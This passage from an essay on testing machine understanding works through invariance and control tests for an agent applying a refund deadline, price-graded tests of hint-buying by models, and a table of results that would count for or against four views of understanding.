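Without the control, passing the invariance test raises the probability that an agent applies the deadline from 40 to 49 percent, which multiplies the odds by 1.4. If the agent has already passed the control, passing the invariance test raises the probability from 64 to 90 percent, which multiplies the odds by 5.1. This increase is larger because the control has removed nearly all the agents that are stable only through rigidity. If an agent passes the invariance test but fails the control, the probability that it applies the deadline falls to 5 percent.

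These numbers depend on the invented starting mix. If the mix had no rigid agents, the invariance test alone would be strong evidence, since 360 of the 380 agents that passed would apply the deadline. But rigid models occur in practice, so a researcher can't assume there are none. Jia's test of whether actions follow the decisive fact therefore includes both requirements.

An agent that passes both tests may still have only memorised that 30 days is a common deadline. Changing the policy's deadline to 23 days would help to settle this.

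### Graded responses

Testing a stake at several levels is more informative than testing it at two. o3 and GPT-5 bought fewer hints as the price rose, so they were reacting to the size of the price and not just to its presence. If a model's rates at five prices all differed but were unrelated to price, they would fall in the expected order only 1 time in 120. The level at which the choice changes also shows how much weight the model gives the stake.

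If the deadline is firm, however, the curve should drop sharply after day 30 rather than decline smoothly. A stricter test changes the deadline as well as the number of days. If the shop extends its deadline to 60 days, the drop should move to day 60. An agent that has only learned to associate large numbers of days with refusal will keep refusing at day 45.

### Results that would count for or against each view

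No experiment can refute the claim that understanding is just the right behaviour, or Block's denial of it, because the two sides disagree about what understanding is and would describe the same results differently. Experiments can test both sides' claims about evidence, as well as the other two views.

| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is the best evidence | Perturbation tests predict decisions in new kinds of case, and internal evidence adds little | Models with matching test results diverge in new cases, as a difference in their mechanisms had predicted |
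| Failures on altered problems reveal memorised patterns | The model states the new rule but gives the familiar problem's answer, most often when that problem is famous | The model does equally well on the altered version, or its errors don't resemble the familiar answer |
| Lapses reflect limits on performance | The lapse disappears with more room to reason, or people make it under the same conditions | The lapse persists after the experimenter removes each suspected limit |
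| The mechanism matters | Internal evidence distinguishes a sound procedure from a shortcut before their decisions differ | Internal evidence keeps failing to improve predictions based on behaviour |

For example, internal readings did not improve predictions of what an edit would do, which favours starting from behaviour. This is only modest evidence, because better tools may improve those predictions. One model can also support different views at different moments. The Othello model tracked the board for most of a game and seems to have switched to shortcuts near the end, so testing it only on openings would have given it too much credit, and testing it only on endings would have given it too little.
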